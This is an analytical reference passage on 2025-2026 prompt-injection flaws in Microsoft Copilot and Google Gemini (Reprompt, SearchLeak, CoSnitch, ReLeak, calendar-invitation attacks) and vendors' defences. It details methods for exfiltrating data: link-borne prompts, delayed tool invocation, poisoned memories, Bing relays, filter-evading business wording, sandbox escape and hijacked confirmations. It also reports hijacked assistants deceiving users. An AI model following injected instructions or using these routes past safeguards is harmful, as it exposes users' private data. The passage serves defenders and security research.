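Measures that control how data can leave generally get better ratings than those that try to control what the model reads, and Rehberger gives vendors similar advice. But Reddy and Gujral describe the ratings as theoretical and state that they ran no experiments, although one sentence in the paper refers to "our tests". The ratings are also not entirely consistent with the text. They argue that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses mail from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects, yet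 provenance gating, which does roughly that, is rated "No".

The paper's argument is stronger on that point, because an email that never enters the prompt can't steer the model. The obstacle is that such restrictions make Copilot less useful. A salesperson wants Copilot to use customers' mail, and the paper acknowledges that the restrictions would sometimes make it miss relevant information.

Two of the "Yes" ratings hold only if the vendor implements the defence carefully. Copilot already had an allow-list, and the Teams address was on it. A new list would have to exclude services that forward requests, or check the final destination instead of the first domain. Human approval has the same weakness, because a user who saw only the Teams address would probably have agreed. A signed proxy looks more secure, because the model can't produce the vendor's signature for an address it has built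 to contain Maya's salary data. Google later took a similar approach by letting Gemini open only addresses already in its search index. *Trust No AI* (2024) reports that Amazon responded to a similar leak in its workplace assistant, Amazon Q for Business, by no longer displaying links.

Gruss wants a more basic change. He traces the flaw to agents that handle trusted and untrusted data "in the same ‘thought process’", and expects a lasting fix to come from either models that better separate instructions from data or mandatory controls in the software around them. Microsoft's changes were more limited, as far as outsiders can tell. Reddy and Gujral say that Copilot now strips the overlooked link notation and embedded images from incoming outside content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside mail. In December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) reported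 that the same research team had found three more zero-click ways to get data out of Copilot.

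## Copilot after EchoLeak: further flaws disclosed in 2026

Five disclosures in 2026, ending with ReLeak, were about data leaking from a Microsoft product called Copilot. Three of them, including ReLeak and SearchLeak, concerned Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace assistant that EchoLeak affected. The other two, Reprompt and CoSnitch, concerned the consumer Copilot that people use with a personal account. The security company Varonis found SearchLeak, Reprompt and CoSnitch.

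Microsoft 365 Copilot and consumer Copilot have access to different data, though news reports often confuse them. The names are easy to mix up because more than 80 products are called Copilot, according to Embrace The Red's write-up of Johann Rehberger's 2026 conference talk. Microsoft 365 Copilot works with a company's mail, calendars, chats and files through the employee's own permissions. Consumer Copilot has a person's past chats and saved memories, and it can read mail and files only in accounts that the person has connected to it.

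All five are demonstrated flaws with no known victims.

| Flaw | Product | Entry and trigger | Within reach | Way out | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reprompt | Consumer Copilot | Link, one click | Personal details and files known to Copilot | Copilot's requests to the attacker's server | August 2025 | January 2026 |
| CVE-2026-24299 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Shared document, ordinary use | Whatever Copilot could find for the user | Font loaded by a page preview | 16 October 2025 | 6 December 2025 (memory), 5 March 2026 (preview) |
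| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Link, one click | Work mail, calendar and files | Image request through Bing | No date given | By June 2026 |
| CoSnitch | Consumer Copilot | Link, one click | Connected mail, calendar and files, chats, memories | Copilot's tool for fetching web pages | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 |
| ReLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email, ordinary use | Whatever Copilot could find for the user | Bing, saved files, code environment | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September to 15 November 2026 |

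### Reprompt: a prompt inside a link

A web address can carry text for the page it opens, just as a link to search results usually contains the search words. Links to consumer Copilot could carry a prompt in the same way, and Copilot ran the prompt when the page opened. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) describes how Dolev Taler of Varonis used this to steal data. The victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address, and Copilot carried out the attacker's prompt in the victim's logged-in session.

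Copilot's safeguard against leaking data to outside servers covered only the first attempt at each request, so a repeated request got through. The attacker's server then replied to Copilot with another instruction, and the exchange could continue for as long as the attacker wanted, even after the victim had closed the chat. An attacker could ask where the user lived or what holidays they had planned, then choose the next question based on the answer. Anyone who inspected the link afterwards would have seen only the opening prompt.

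Varonis said there was no limit to the amount or type of data an attacker could take, but in practice an attacker could take only what consumer Copilot could reach. The attack did not affect companies using Microsoft 365 Copilot.

Reprompt exploited a fault in the web page's software, which passed text from a link to the model as if the user had typed it. Even a model that could perfectly distinguish the user's words from a stranger's would have followed its instructions. The Hacker News attributes the flaw to the model's inability to tell a user's instructions from text that arrives in a request, but that explanation fits EchoLeak better. The page can prevent the attack by putting the text in the box and waiting for the user to press Enter. Varonis reported the flaw in August 2025 and Microsoft patched it in January 2026, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could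 have drained your inbox*.

### CVE-2026-24299: instructions that stay in memory

Rehberger's findings in Microsoft 365 Copilot combined a new way out with a way to make an injection last.

In the autumn of 2025, a few months after EchoLeak, he noticed that Copilot could write a web page and display it inside the chat. Web pages can load items from other servers, so this was potentially another way to leak data. As precautions, Microsoft removed images from the preview and showed users the page's code unless they switched to the preview. But pages also load fonts, and Copilot's list of permitted font servers was less strict than its list for images. The planted instructions could also ask Copilot to show the preview, so users didn't have to switch to it themselves.

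In one demonstration, the victim opened a shared Word document and typed a greeting to Copilot. Copilot followed instructions hidden in the document, searched the victim's mailbox for an email containing a code, and wrote the email's text into the address of a font. The request for the font then sent the text to Rehberger's server. The attack worked in Word on the desktop, Word Online and Excel. Because the instructions started a new search, the attacker could target any message or file Copilot could find for the user, which was not possible with the published version of EchoLeak.

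Rehberger calls this a zero-click attack, but the victim had to open a stranger's document and use Copilot in it, which is more than EchoLeak required.

He also found that the content security policy, the browser's list of permitted domains, differed between Copilot surfaces such as its main chat, SharePoint and Excel Online. The lists included test environments and what looked like individual employees' usernames. He concluded that the policy is not a reliable security boundary in Copilot.

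Microsoft 365 Copilot also has a long-term memory, which saves notes about the user, such as a preferred language, for use in later conversations. An injection normally works only while the hostile text is in the prompt, so EchoLeak's email had to be retrieved each time. But an instruction saved as a memory remains after the document it came from is gone.

Rehberger's demonstration had four stages:

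1. The victim uploaded a biography of Albert Einstein with instructions buried in the middle, and asked for a summary.
2. Copilot gave a normal summary that ended by asking whether the information was helpful.
3. The victim answered yes or no. Either answer triggered the buried instructions, and Copilot saved a memory.
4. In a later conversation the victim mentioned a secret. Following the saved memory, Copilot opened a preview with the secret in a font's address, and the secret left the company.

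The harmless question matters because Copilot then writes the memory in response to a message from the user. Rehberger calls this technique delayed tool invocation, and says it often gets past guardrails that would stop an immediate command. The victim's only clue was a line of small print reading "Memory updated". An attacker could also use this technique to delete memories, including the malicious one.

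Microsoft had switched memory on by default for business customers. According to its April 2026 documentation, changes to memory create no entries in Purview, the Microsoft product that companies use for audit logs. An investigator could therefore find a suspicious memory in an employee's settings but would have no log of when it was saved or which document it came from. Rehberger recommends that Copilot save a memory automatically only when the user's own message clearly asks for it, and otherwise suggest the memory and wait for the user's approval.

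Rehberger reported the preview flaw on 16 October 2025 and sent Microsoft the full attack, which persisted in memory, on 19 November. Microsoft reported the memory flaw fixed on 6 December but did not finish fixing the preview flaw until 5 March 2026. In between, an attacker could no longer store the attack in memory but could still carry it out once. Rehberger thinks the memory fix probably consists of further model training and filters on incoming content, which would make the attack harder but not impossible.

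Poisoned memory can also do harm without leaking data. In a hypothetical example from Microsoft, a finance chief clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog post, which plants a preference for one cloud computing supplier in the assistant's memory. Weeks later, the finance chief asks the assistant to compare suppliers, and it strongly recommends that one. Controls on outgoing data would not detect this, because the harm comes from a bad contract.

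### SearchLeak: how Bing got around the list of permitted domains

Varonis next looked at Enterprise Search, the part of Microsoft 365 Copilot that finds an employee's emails, meetings and files. The address of its search page could contain a query, which Copilot treated as instructions as well as search words. Varonis had used the same entry point for Reprompt, and Taler was surprised that it worked in a business product with additional guardrails. Enterprise Search can do less than the full chatbot, but an attacker looking for data mainly needs it to search.

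The victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft 365 address. Copilot then followed the prompt in the link, found an email and put its subject line in the address of an image. Two safeguards should have stopped the image from loading.

One was a step that wraps Copilot's output in a code block, so that the browser displays any markup as plain text. Copilot applied the wrapper only when it had finished the answer. But answers appear piece by piece, and the browser requested the image as soon as the relevant piece arrived, before the wrapper was in place. This is called a race condition, meaning that the result depends on which of two events happens first. Taler advises cleaning each piece of output before the browser displays it.

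The other safeguard was the content security policy, which blocked images from unknown servers but allowed any address under bing.com. Bing, Microsoft's search engine, has a search-by-image feature that takes the address of a picture, which Bing's own servers then fetch to analyse.

Maya's case from the start of this reference shows why the list of permitted domains did not help. The stranger wants the title and time of her next meeting. The image address in Copilot's answer begins with Bing's domain but contains a second address, which points to a picture on the stranger's server and includes the text "Harbour bid, 14:00". Maya's browser finds Bing on the list and sends the request. Bing then requests the picture from the stranger's server, and the meeting appears in the stranger's log. The content security policy governs only Maya's browser, which has contacted only Bing. Security researchers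 call this server-side request forgery, because an outsider gets a trusted server to send a request that the outsider has chosen.

EchoLeak had used a Microsoft Teams service in the same way. Bing suited the purpose particularly well because Microsoft had reason to trust its own search engine, and a search engine has to fetch content from across the web. Microsoft can hardly stop Bing from doing that, but it could let Copilot load pictures only from the parts of Bing that don't fetch other addresses on request. Taler similarly advises security teams to treat any permitted domain that fetches user-supplied addresses as a possible route for leaking data.

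Copilot searched with the victim's permissions, so the attack could reach mail, calendar entries, and files in SharePoint and OneDrive. The worked example extracted one email subject line. Subject lines sometimes contain login codes, which The Next Web considers among the most urgent targets, but these codes expire within minutes, so the victim would have to click at the right moment. Taler also lists salary information and acquisition plans as possible targets, but he infers this from Copilot's access and does not describe taking either.

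Microsoft recorded the flaw as CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June 2026 and rated it critical, although its CVSS score was a medium 6.5. The Next Web attributes the lower score to the click that the attack required. That click was easy to get because the link led to Microsoft, so it would pass the usual check of where a link leads. Taler recommends looking out for Microsoft 365 links with long encoded queries, which few employees are likely to do.

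Microsoft fixed SearchLeak on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The company said it had no evidence of misuse. Taler does not say when Varonis reported the flaw, so it is unknown how long Microsoft took to fix it.

### CoSnitch: connected accounts in consumer Copilot

Varonis found its next flaw, described in *CoSnitch* (2026), by questioning consumer Copilot about its own design. The researchers asked how a link could run a prompt without the user pressing Enter. Copilot said this was impossible, but it gave a technical reason each time, which the researchers used to ask another question. One answer mentioned an undocumented setting in Copilot's web address and the protections that were supposed to have disabled it. When the researchers tried the setting, the prompt in a link ran as soon as the page opened. Without it, the text only appeared in the prompt box.

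Varonis calls this method "meta-hacking". A chatbot's description of its own software can easily be wrong, so the working link is better evidence than anything Copilot wrote. Rehberger had similarly asked Copilot for as many ways as possible to load an outside resource in a page, and one of its suggestions got past the preview's image filter.

The prompt could make Copilot read any account the victim had connected, including Gmail, Google Drive, Google Calendar and OneDrive, as well as past chats and memories. In one test, Copilot retrieved the full text of an email containing a password. The prompt then made Copilot write the data into a web address and summarise the page at that address, which sent the data out. Copilot fetched the page itself, so the browser's list of permitted domains did not apply. To monitoring software, the request looked like any other Copilot request to read a web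 page.

CoSnitch threatens companies only where employees have connected work accounts to the consumer product. Varonis describes it more broadly as a threat to companies, and has an interest in doing so because it sells software for monitoring company data. Its advice to connect as few services as possible is still sensible, since each connection increases what one click can expose.

The report also covers a memory attack that does not need the special link. The victim asks Copilot to summarise a web page that contains hidden instructions. Copilot returns a plausible summary and saves the attacker's instructions as a memory. In one example, the researchers used a saved memory to make Copilot say that a security flaw posed no risk. Changing the victim's password, forcing a logout and re-enrolling the device are standard responses to a break-in, but none of them clears Copilot's memory. Users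 can delete the injected memory in the memory settings if they know it is there, although Varonis says the injection persists "forever".

Varonis reported CoSnitch to Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft shipped patches on 18 August 2026. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* lists it as CVE-2026-24301, with a severity score of 8.8. CoSnitch is not an attack on the Reprompt patch, because Varonis reported it before Microsoft released that patch in January. Still, the January patch left open another way for a link to run a prompt, which Microsoft already knew about and took another seven months to close.

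### ReLeak: three more ways out

The team that found EchoLeak tested Microsoft 365 Copilot again in the summer of 2026, and Simonovich published the results on 3 December. Antipov (2026) reports in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* that this time AI agents helped the researchers by writing test cases, analysing Copilot's refusals and adjusting the next attempt.

Like EchoLeak, the attack began with an unopened email that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary request. Microsoft's filter against injected instructions should then have caught the email. Copilot refused a direct instruction but complied when the researchers presented it as a "routine business requirement", according to Cato's report, quoted in TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*. EchoLeak's email had got past the filter with a similar disguise.

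Copilot could then look up anything the employee had permission to read. The researchers found three separate ways to get it out.

In the flaw Microsoft recorded as CVE-2026-124115, Copilot wrote confidential data into an image address in its answer. The employee's browser loaded the image, and Bing forwarded the data to the attacker's server. Antipov notes the similarity to SearchLeak, which had needed a click. Infosecurity Magazine and Antipov both name Bing as the service that passed the data on. TechRadar gives Teams as an example, but Teams was the relay in EchoLeak.

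**Saved files.** Copilot can create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files and save them to OneDrive or SharePoint. The email made Copilot save a file containing a web address with confidential data in it. Microsoft's systems requested that address when they processed the file in the background. In the researchers' tests, this sent the data out between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the file.

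This route, CVE-2026-124132, avoided every safeguard on Copilot's answers. Removing links from an answer, displaying markup as text and limiting the browser's image sources all protect what appears on the employee's screen. Here the data was in a file, and one of Microsoft's servers made the request. According to TechRadar, the background service inspects saved files. Such a service may need to visit a link to check whether it is dangerous, but if the link contains stolen data, the visit sends that data to the attacker.

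**The code environment.** Copilot has a code interpreter that writes and runs Python programs, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. The programs run in a sandbox, a temporary computer isolated from other systems. According to Microsoft's documentation, the sandbox allows no incoming or outgoing traffic, so that code can't send data to outside servers, and is deleted after each session. The researchers nevertheless sent data from the sandbox directly to their own server.

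According to TechRadar, settings inside the sandbox directed programs through an intermediary, but code in the sandbox could remove those settings and connect directly. If so, the block on outside traffic depended partly on the restricted code leaving the settings in place. A reliable block would have to be outside the sandbox, where no program inside could change it. Agents that companies build with Microsoft's Agent Builder or Copilot Studio can also use the code interpreter, but Antipov reports no confirmation that the flaw affected them.

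Microsoft first gave the code flaw, CVE-2026-78501, a severity score of 7.4, then raised it to 8.6. The other two CVE numbers were still "reserved" when Infosecurity Magazine reported on them, so they had no public score or description. The magazine also reported that the researchers did not combine the three routes in a single attack, and that Cato knew of no affected customers.

Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft fixed the code environment on 17 September, the saved-file route on 11 November and the Bing route on 15 November. The press accounts don't give the report date for each flaw, but the dates imply that Microsoft made the first fix four to seven weeks after the report and the other two after 12 to 16 weeks.

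### Microsoft's defences and Cato's verdict

Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Microsoft had set out its own approach in July 2025, a month after that flaw became public, and described several layers:

- Prevention makes the model less likely to follow hostile text. It includes stricter standing instructions and a technique called Spotlighting, which helps the model to recognise untrusted input.
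- Detection looks for attacks as they happen, using a tool called Prompt Shields that reports to Microsoft's security software.
- Limits on damage assume that some attacks will succeed. They include controls on which data Copilot can use, requests for the user's consent, and deterministic blocks on known ways of leaking data.

Microsoft also funds research into safer designs and advises people who build such systems to assume that indirect prompt injection is inevitable.

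There has been some progress on prevention and detection. Copilot refused the plainest version of ReLeak's instruction, and Microsoft says that in several cases it could no longer reproduce attacks that researchers had reported. When Rehberger retried one of his attacks on consumer Copilot shortly before his talk, Copilot consistently blocked the document. But Microsoft already knew about that attack, and when ReLeak tested new wording, it got through. Neither Microsoft nor the researchers have published success rates from before and after EchoLeak, so outsiders can't tell how much harder injection has become.

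Microsoft may be fixing flaws faster. EchoLeak and Reprompt each took about five months to fix, while the three ReLeak flaws each took less than four. The exception is CoSnitch, a flaw in the consumer product, which took about eight months.

The evidence for Cato's verdict is strongest on getting data out, where Microsoft's promise covers *known* methods. SearchLeak had made Bing a known method by June 2026, yet at the end of July or in August Cato could still get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot through Bing, and that route stayed open until 15 November. The two attacks may have used different features of Bing, in which case Microsoft's June repair was correct but too narrow. Either way, Copilot's pages still trusted a domain that would forward data, more than a year after EchoLeak had exposed the same weakness through Teams. The content security policy was already in place when EchoLeak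 got around it, although TechRadar writes that Microsoft introduced it in response to EchoLeak.

Microsoft also kept adding features that could send data out. The page preview, which loaded fonts from outside servers, appeared within months of EchoLeak. Long-term memory, saved files and the code environment each needed its own safeguards, and researchers found gaps in all of them. Cato also makes this point in its report, and the added features explain the repeated flaws better than carelessness about any one flaw does.

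A single rule on destinations would cover several of these gaps. Google, for example, lets Gemini open only search-indexed addresses unprompted, and OpenAI has a similar rule for ChatGPT. Rehberger did not think Copilot had one as of spring 2026. Applied to the final destination, such a rule would have stopped the image that Bing fetched in SearchLeak and the font in Rehberger's attack, but not code that connects directly to the internet.

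The number of disclosures is weaker evidence, because more researchers are looking at Copilot and Cato's AI agents can try more variations than a person could. Even a careful vendor would have seen more reports in 2026. The Next Web counts EchoLeak, Reprompt and SearchLeak as three disclosures in six months, each defeating the previous fix, but they span a year, and Reprompt affected a different product from the other two. Cato and Varonis also sell protection against the kind of attack they report.

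Cato's verdict is therefore too sweeping about Microsoft's filters and repairs, but fair about its control over where data can go. By Microsoft's own guidance, that control matters more, since a designer who expects injections to succeed has to rely on containing them. The consent requests on Microsoft's list did not help in ReLeak, because Copilot sent the data without asking. Users would not want to approve every picture in an answer, but Copilot could reasonably ask before it runs code or saves a file while an outsider's email is in the prompt.

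## Gemini and calendar invitations, 2025 and 2026

Gemini in Google Workspace can create and delete calendar events and answer questions about them. Researchers published two attacks on Gemini that began with a calendar invitation, one in August 2025 and the other in January 2026. In the second, the data also left through the calendar, so the attack did not need the image addresses or forwarding services that researchers had used against Copilot. Both attacks were demonstrations, with no known victims.

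### Instructions in a meeting title

In *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair attacked Gemini's web and mobile apps and the Gemini version of Google Assistant. Nassi and Cohen are university researchers, and Yair works for the security company SafeBreach. They ran every test on their own accounts.

The researchers assume an attacker who has a laptop and knows the victim's email address. He needs no expertise in machine learning or inside knowledge of Gemini. A setting determines whether the victim's calendar adds invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user has responded by email. The researchers expect most people to keep the default, which adds invitations from strangers. Google also warns that the "known senders" option may reveal to a sender that he is not among the user's contacts, which could put some people off choosing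 it. An attacker who is a colleague, a former friend or a spouse may count as a known sender anyway.

Most of the attacks followed the same pattern:

1. The attacker sent an invitation with instructions for the model in its title.
2. The user asked Gemini about upcoming events, and Gemini read the title along with the others.
3. Gemini listed the events. The planted instructions told it to wait for the user's next message.
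4. The user said "thanks", and Gemini carried out the instructions.

Waiting for the user's next message got around one of Gemini's safeguards. Gemini has a main model that plans each task and hands parts of it to specialised components, such as one for the calendar and one for home devices. A component can't start another component, so hostile text in the calendar component should not be able to operate a window. But the calendar component passes its results to the main model, and those results included the title, which contained the instructions. When the user's next message arrived, the main model had the instructions in its context and could start any component. Johann Rehberger had already used this technique, called delayed tool invocation, to plant a memory in Gemini, and he later used it on Copilot.

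In the tests, Gemini deleted an event at random, read abuse aloud and recommended a crowdfunding project of the attacker's choice. Through Google Home, it opened windows and turned on a boiler and lights. On Android phones it could also start other apps. It joined the attacker's Zoom call and streamed video of the user, and it opened a web page that revealed the user's rough location from the phone's IP address. It leaked the titles of six meetings by opening a web address that contained them. A similar attack, planted in the subject line of an email, leaked the subject of another email.

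The researchers count 14 demonstrated attacks in their abstract and say they recorded videos of all of them, but their detailed account supports about 11. For disinformation, they rely on Rehberger's attack on Gemini's memory. They describe phishing and a self-spreading email worm as things an attacker could do with the same methods.

The researchers place the attack between zero-click and one-click, because the user has to ask about meetings or mail. By the definition used in this reference it is zero-click, since people ask such questions and thank the assistant in ordinary use. Nassi and colleagues don't report success rates, but *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a later analysis of such attacks, notes that a question about the calendar is not guaranteed to activate the planted text.

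### How the researchers rated the risk

Nassi and colleagues adapted a risk method from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. An attack's impact is its worst score for financial, operational, safety or privacy harm. Its likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack. Most of these attacks scored 3 for needing only ordinary equipment, 2 for needing a computing graduate's expertise, 3 for being possible at any time, 2 for needing only an email address, 3 for taking less than a day to prepare and 2 for depending on something the user does often. The average is 2.5, and anything from 2.4 up counts as "very likely".

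| Risk found | Attacks | Risk with the proposed defences |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Streaming video of the user, opening windows, leaking emails, email worm | Medium |
| Very high | Leaking meetings, phishing | Medium |
| High | Abusive messages, turning on the boiler, turning on lights, locating the user | Low |
| Medium | Spam, deleting events, downloading a file | Very low |
| Low | Disinformation | Very low |

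The researchers conclude that 73% of the threats are high to critical, but 10 of the 14 threats they list are, or 71%. The difference may be because their table has separate entries for the Zoom attack by invitation and by email. Counting it twice would make 11 of 15.

A bigger problem is that none of the six scores measures how often the attack works. If reliability were a seventh score, an attack that never worked would get a 0 and still average 15 ÷ 7 = 2.1, which counts as "likely". The ratings are therefore a reasonable guide to how little an attacker needs and how much harm a successful attack could do, but a poor guide to how often attacks would succeed. They also concern private individuals, and a leaked list of meeting titles could harm a company more than the method's "severe" privacy rating suggests.

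The researchers did not test their proposed defences, so the lower ratings in the last column are estimates too. They assumed that getting past the defences would take doctoral-level expertise, a cluster of specialised processors, detailed knowledge of them and months of work, which lowers the average to 7 ÷ 6 = 1.17, just inside the range for "unlikely".

### Google's layers

Nassi and colleagues reported their findings on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to deal with them. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), published on 13 June, thanks the three researchers and describes five layers built into Gemini:

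- "Prompt injection content classifiers" are separate machine learning models that look for malicious instructions in emails and files and filter out the harmful items.
- "Security thought reinforcement" places reminders around the material in the prompt, telling the model to do the user's task and ignore other instructions.
- "Markdown sanitization and suspicious URL redaction" stops Gemini from showing images from outside addresses and removes links that Google considers unsafe.
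- The "user confirmation framework" makes Gemini ask before certain risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event.
- "End-user security mitigation notifications" tell users when Gemini has blocked something and link to a help page.

Google also trains Gemini itself on example attacks, many of them from an automated system that Google DeepMind (2025) built to attack it continually.

Google says the rule on images makes EchoLeak's method "not applicable to Gemini". But Nassi and colleagues had used the phone's browser, which the rule doesn't cover. They write that the five measures were either ineffective or not yet in place when they ran their tests.

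In a statement printed with the study, Google says it has since begun requiring the user's explicit approval for risky operations that involve Workspace data, several apps or home devices, improved its detection of bad links, and added a classifier to detect planted instructions. Google reports that the defences held when it reran the researchers' original prompts with many variations, but it gives no figures. It also calls the attacks "theoretical", although the researchers had carried out most of them on the live product.

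### Miggo's attack

In January 2026 the security company Miggo described an attack that moved data from one calendar entry to another. According to Miggo's *Weaponizing calendar invites*, the attacker put instructions in the event description of an invitation, and they remained inactive until the user asked Gemini about the schedule. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) gives a question about Tuesday's meetings as an example.

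Gemini then summarised all the user's meetings, including private ones, on a day the attacker had chosen. It created a new event with the summary in the description, where the attacker could read it, and gave the user the plausible answer that the time slot was free.

Whether the attacker could see the new event depended on the organisation's settings. The Hacker News quotes Miggo as saying that it was visible "in many enterprise calendar configurations", while SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) says only "some". The most obvious case is a company that lets employees see the details of one another's events. A colleague could then read the summary, but an outsider with only an email address could not, unless the calendar was shared more widely. An attack limited to colleagues would resemble the one on Slack AI, in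 which the attacker needed an account in the victim's workspace. It could still do serious harm, because people mark meetings as private mainly to hide them from colleagues.

Miggo's example uses Saturday 19 July, which matches the 2025 calendar, so the tests probably took place around then, soon after Google had described its five layers. Android Authority's *This Gemini Calendar trick turns a simple invite into a privacy nightmare* (2026) reports that Liad Eliyahu, Miggo's head of research, said the attack worked despite the changes Google had made after the SafeBreach study. Google may not have finished rolling out every change when Miggo ran the tests. Even so, a plainly worded invitation got through without the specialised equipment that Nassi and colleagues assumed an attacker would need.

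### What sets calendars apart

Strangers can send both emails and calendar invitations, but invitations give an attacker an added advantage. Google Calendar often adds them as soon as they arrive, which is convenient for flights and work meetings (Captain, 2026, *The Google Calendar Setting That Could Put You at Risk*). The hostile text then appears among the user's own appointments even if the user has not accepted the invitation.

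An invitation is also much more likely than an email to reach the model. EchoLeak's email had to cover many subjects because Copilot would retrieve it only if it resembled the employee's question. With a calendar, the attacker can predict both the question and what Gemini will read to answer it. Android Authority reports that Gemini scans every event to answer a question such as "Am I free on Saturday?". SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* adds that Gemini reads the titles, times, attendees and descriptions. If the stranger who emailed Maya sent her an invitation for Saturday instead, he wouldn't have to know anything about her work, because the event would be relevant whenever she asked about that day.

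Attackers can also use the calendar to extract data. Google's rules on images and links work by checking web addresses, as does its later rule that Gemini may open an address unprompted only if it is in Google's search index. Miggo's attack did not need a web address to extract the data, because Gemini wrote the summary into a Google Calendar event, where the attacker read it with ordinary viewing rights. A company monitoring its network for connections to unusual outside servers would have found none.

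Captain recommends changing the setting so that an event appears only after the user responds to the invitation by email. This would keep a stranger's event off the calendar. It would protect less against invitations from colleagues, which people routinely accept without reading the full description. The email announcing the invitation would still be in the inbox, and Nassi and colleagues showed that instructions in an email's subject line could also steer Gemini.

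### Why the instructions looked normal

Dataconomy's *Miggo Security bypasses Google Gemini defenses via calendar invites* (2026) explains that Google uses a separate model to detect malicious prompts, and that this model classified Miggo's instructions as safe. This is understandable because people do ask Gemini to summarise a day's meetings, create an event with notes in it and say whether a slot is free, and Miggo had worded the text like a request from a busy user.

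Miggo says the text's syntax was harmless but its meaning was not. Many older attacks contain telltale characters or commands that a filter can search for, such as fragments of database code in a form that asks for a name. Miggo's wording didn't need to include anything like that. The request was hostile because someone other than the user had written it and someone other than the user would be able to read the result. A classifier can't learn either fact from the words alone.

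The calendar software does record both who organised each event and who may view it. Miggo wants defences that take this kind of context into account, and Nassi and colleagues had already proposed a rule that would use it. Once Gemini had read material from someone else, it would have to ask the user before taking certain actions, however innocently an attacker had phrased that material.

But other people write much of what is in a calendar. If colleagues organise most of Maya's meetings, nearly every question about her week brings their text into the prompt, and the rule would make Gemini ask for approval almost every time she wanted a follow-up action. Google could apply the rule only to events from outside the company, but that would not stop a hostile colleague, who is probably the most realistic attacker in Miggo's case.

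Google confirmed the flaw and added protections against this type of attack, but the published accounts don't describe them. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026), published in April 2026, describes Google's defences more generally. Gavish writes that indirect prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you “solve” and move on". Google collects new attacks from its own testers, outside researchers and public reports, generates variations on them and uses the results to retrain its classifiers. It also has deterministic defences, which it can update quickly without retraining a model. These include user confirmation, cleaning of web addresses and "tool chaining policies", which govern how one action may follow another.

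Of these, a tool chaining policy seems best suited to stopping Miggo's attack. It could prevent Gemini from reading private meetings and then writing them into an event that other people can see. Gavish does not say whether Google has such a policy. He reports that training has lowered the success rate of attacks, but he gives no rates. He also reports that Google measures each defence by running simulated attacks with and without it, again without giving rates.

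### Where confirmation helps

Google illustrates user confirmation with a request to delete all of Saturday's events. Gemini finds three, shows their details and asks whether to go ahead. The user can compare the list with what she wanted, so a mistake or an attack would be easy to spot. Confirmation should also work well against the odder effects in the 2025 study. If Maya thanks Gemini for reading out her meetings and it asks whether to open the bedroom window, she will probably say no, and she will know that something is wrong.

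Miggo's attack would be harder to catch by asking the user for confirmation. Maya has asked whether she is free on Saturday, so a request from Gemini to add an entry that day looks like part of the same task. To see a reason to refuse, she would have to read the entry's description, notice that it lists her private meetings and know who else can see it. If the confirmation box showed only the title and time, she would have no reason to object.

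Users are also likely to approve requests by habit. Creating events is one of a calendar assistant's main functions, and if Gemini asked every time, most users would soon press "yes" without reading. Nassi and colleagues argue that users can't be relied on to make up for a system's weaknesses, because most are not security experts and may not understand the permissions they have given. They therefore left one measure, a countdown that lets the action go ahead unless the user cancels it, out of their estimate of the remaining risk. They kept measures that ask for confirmation, which also depend on the user's attention but are safer when it lapses, because the action doesn't happen unless the user approves it.

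Users become less attentive to confirmation requests when they see them often, so confirmation works best for rare actions with serious effects. Google roughly follows this principle by asking for confirmation of deletions, home device actions and transfers between apps. For routine actions, software can often remove the danger without asking. If Gemini had marked every event it created as private, and planted text could not have changed that, Miggo's summary would have stayed hidden from colleagues and Maya would have had nothing to approve.

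A later attack targeted the confirmation step. In June 2026 Yair, a co-author of the invitation study, showed that hostile notifications from apps such as WhatsApp and Slack could steer Gemini on Android phones. Jungco (2026), in *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users*, reports that Yair got past the protections Google had added after that study. When the user answered "yes" to a harmless spoken question, Gemini could treat the answer as approval of a different, hidden action. Possible results included control of home devices, unauthorised video and false entries in Gemini's long-term memory.

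Confirmation is deterministic, as Gavish classifies it, only if software outside the model asks the user and ties the answer to one specific action. If the model words the question itself, an attacker who steers the model can change the question too, just as EchoLeak's email could suppress the citations that Copilot's model produced. Jungco reports that Google's fix was to improve its content classifiers, which try to catch the hostile notification before the confirmation step, and that the researchers found no sign that anyone had used the attack. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications*, dates the fix to November 2025, seven months before Yair published.

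In December 2025 Google also fixed GeminiJack, a zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise. The OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, records that the flaw exposed corporate Gmail, Calendar and Docs data and that no harm was reported.

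## ChatGPT connected to Gmail and cloud files, 2025 and 2026

Microsoft runs both Copilot and the mailboxes Copilot reads, and Google runs both Gemini and Gmail. When someone connects ChatGPT to Gmail, Google holds the mail but OpenAI runs the assistant, so neither company sees everything that happens. Between August 2025 and September 2026, researchers published four attacks on ChatGPT accounts connected to Gmail or Google Drive. In the first, AgentFlayer, the data left through the user's browser, as it had in EchoLeak. In the other three, it left from OpenAI's servers. All four are demonstrated flaws with no known victims.

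### Connecting an account

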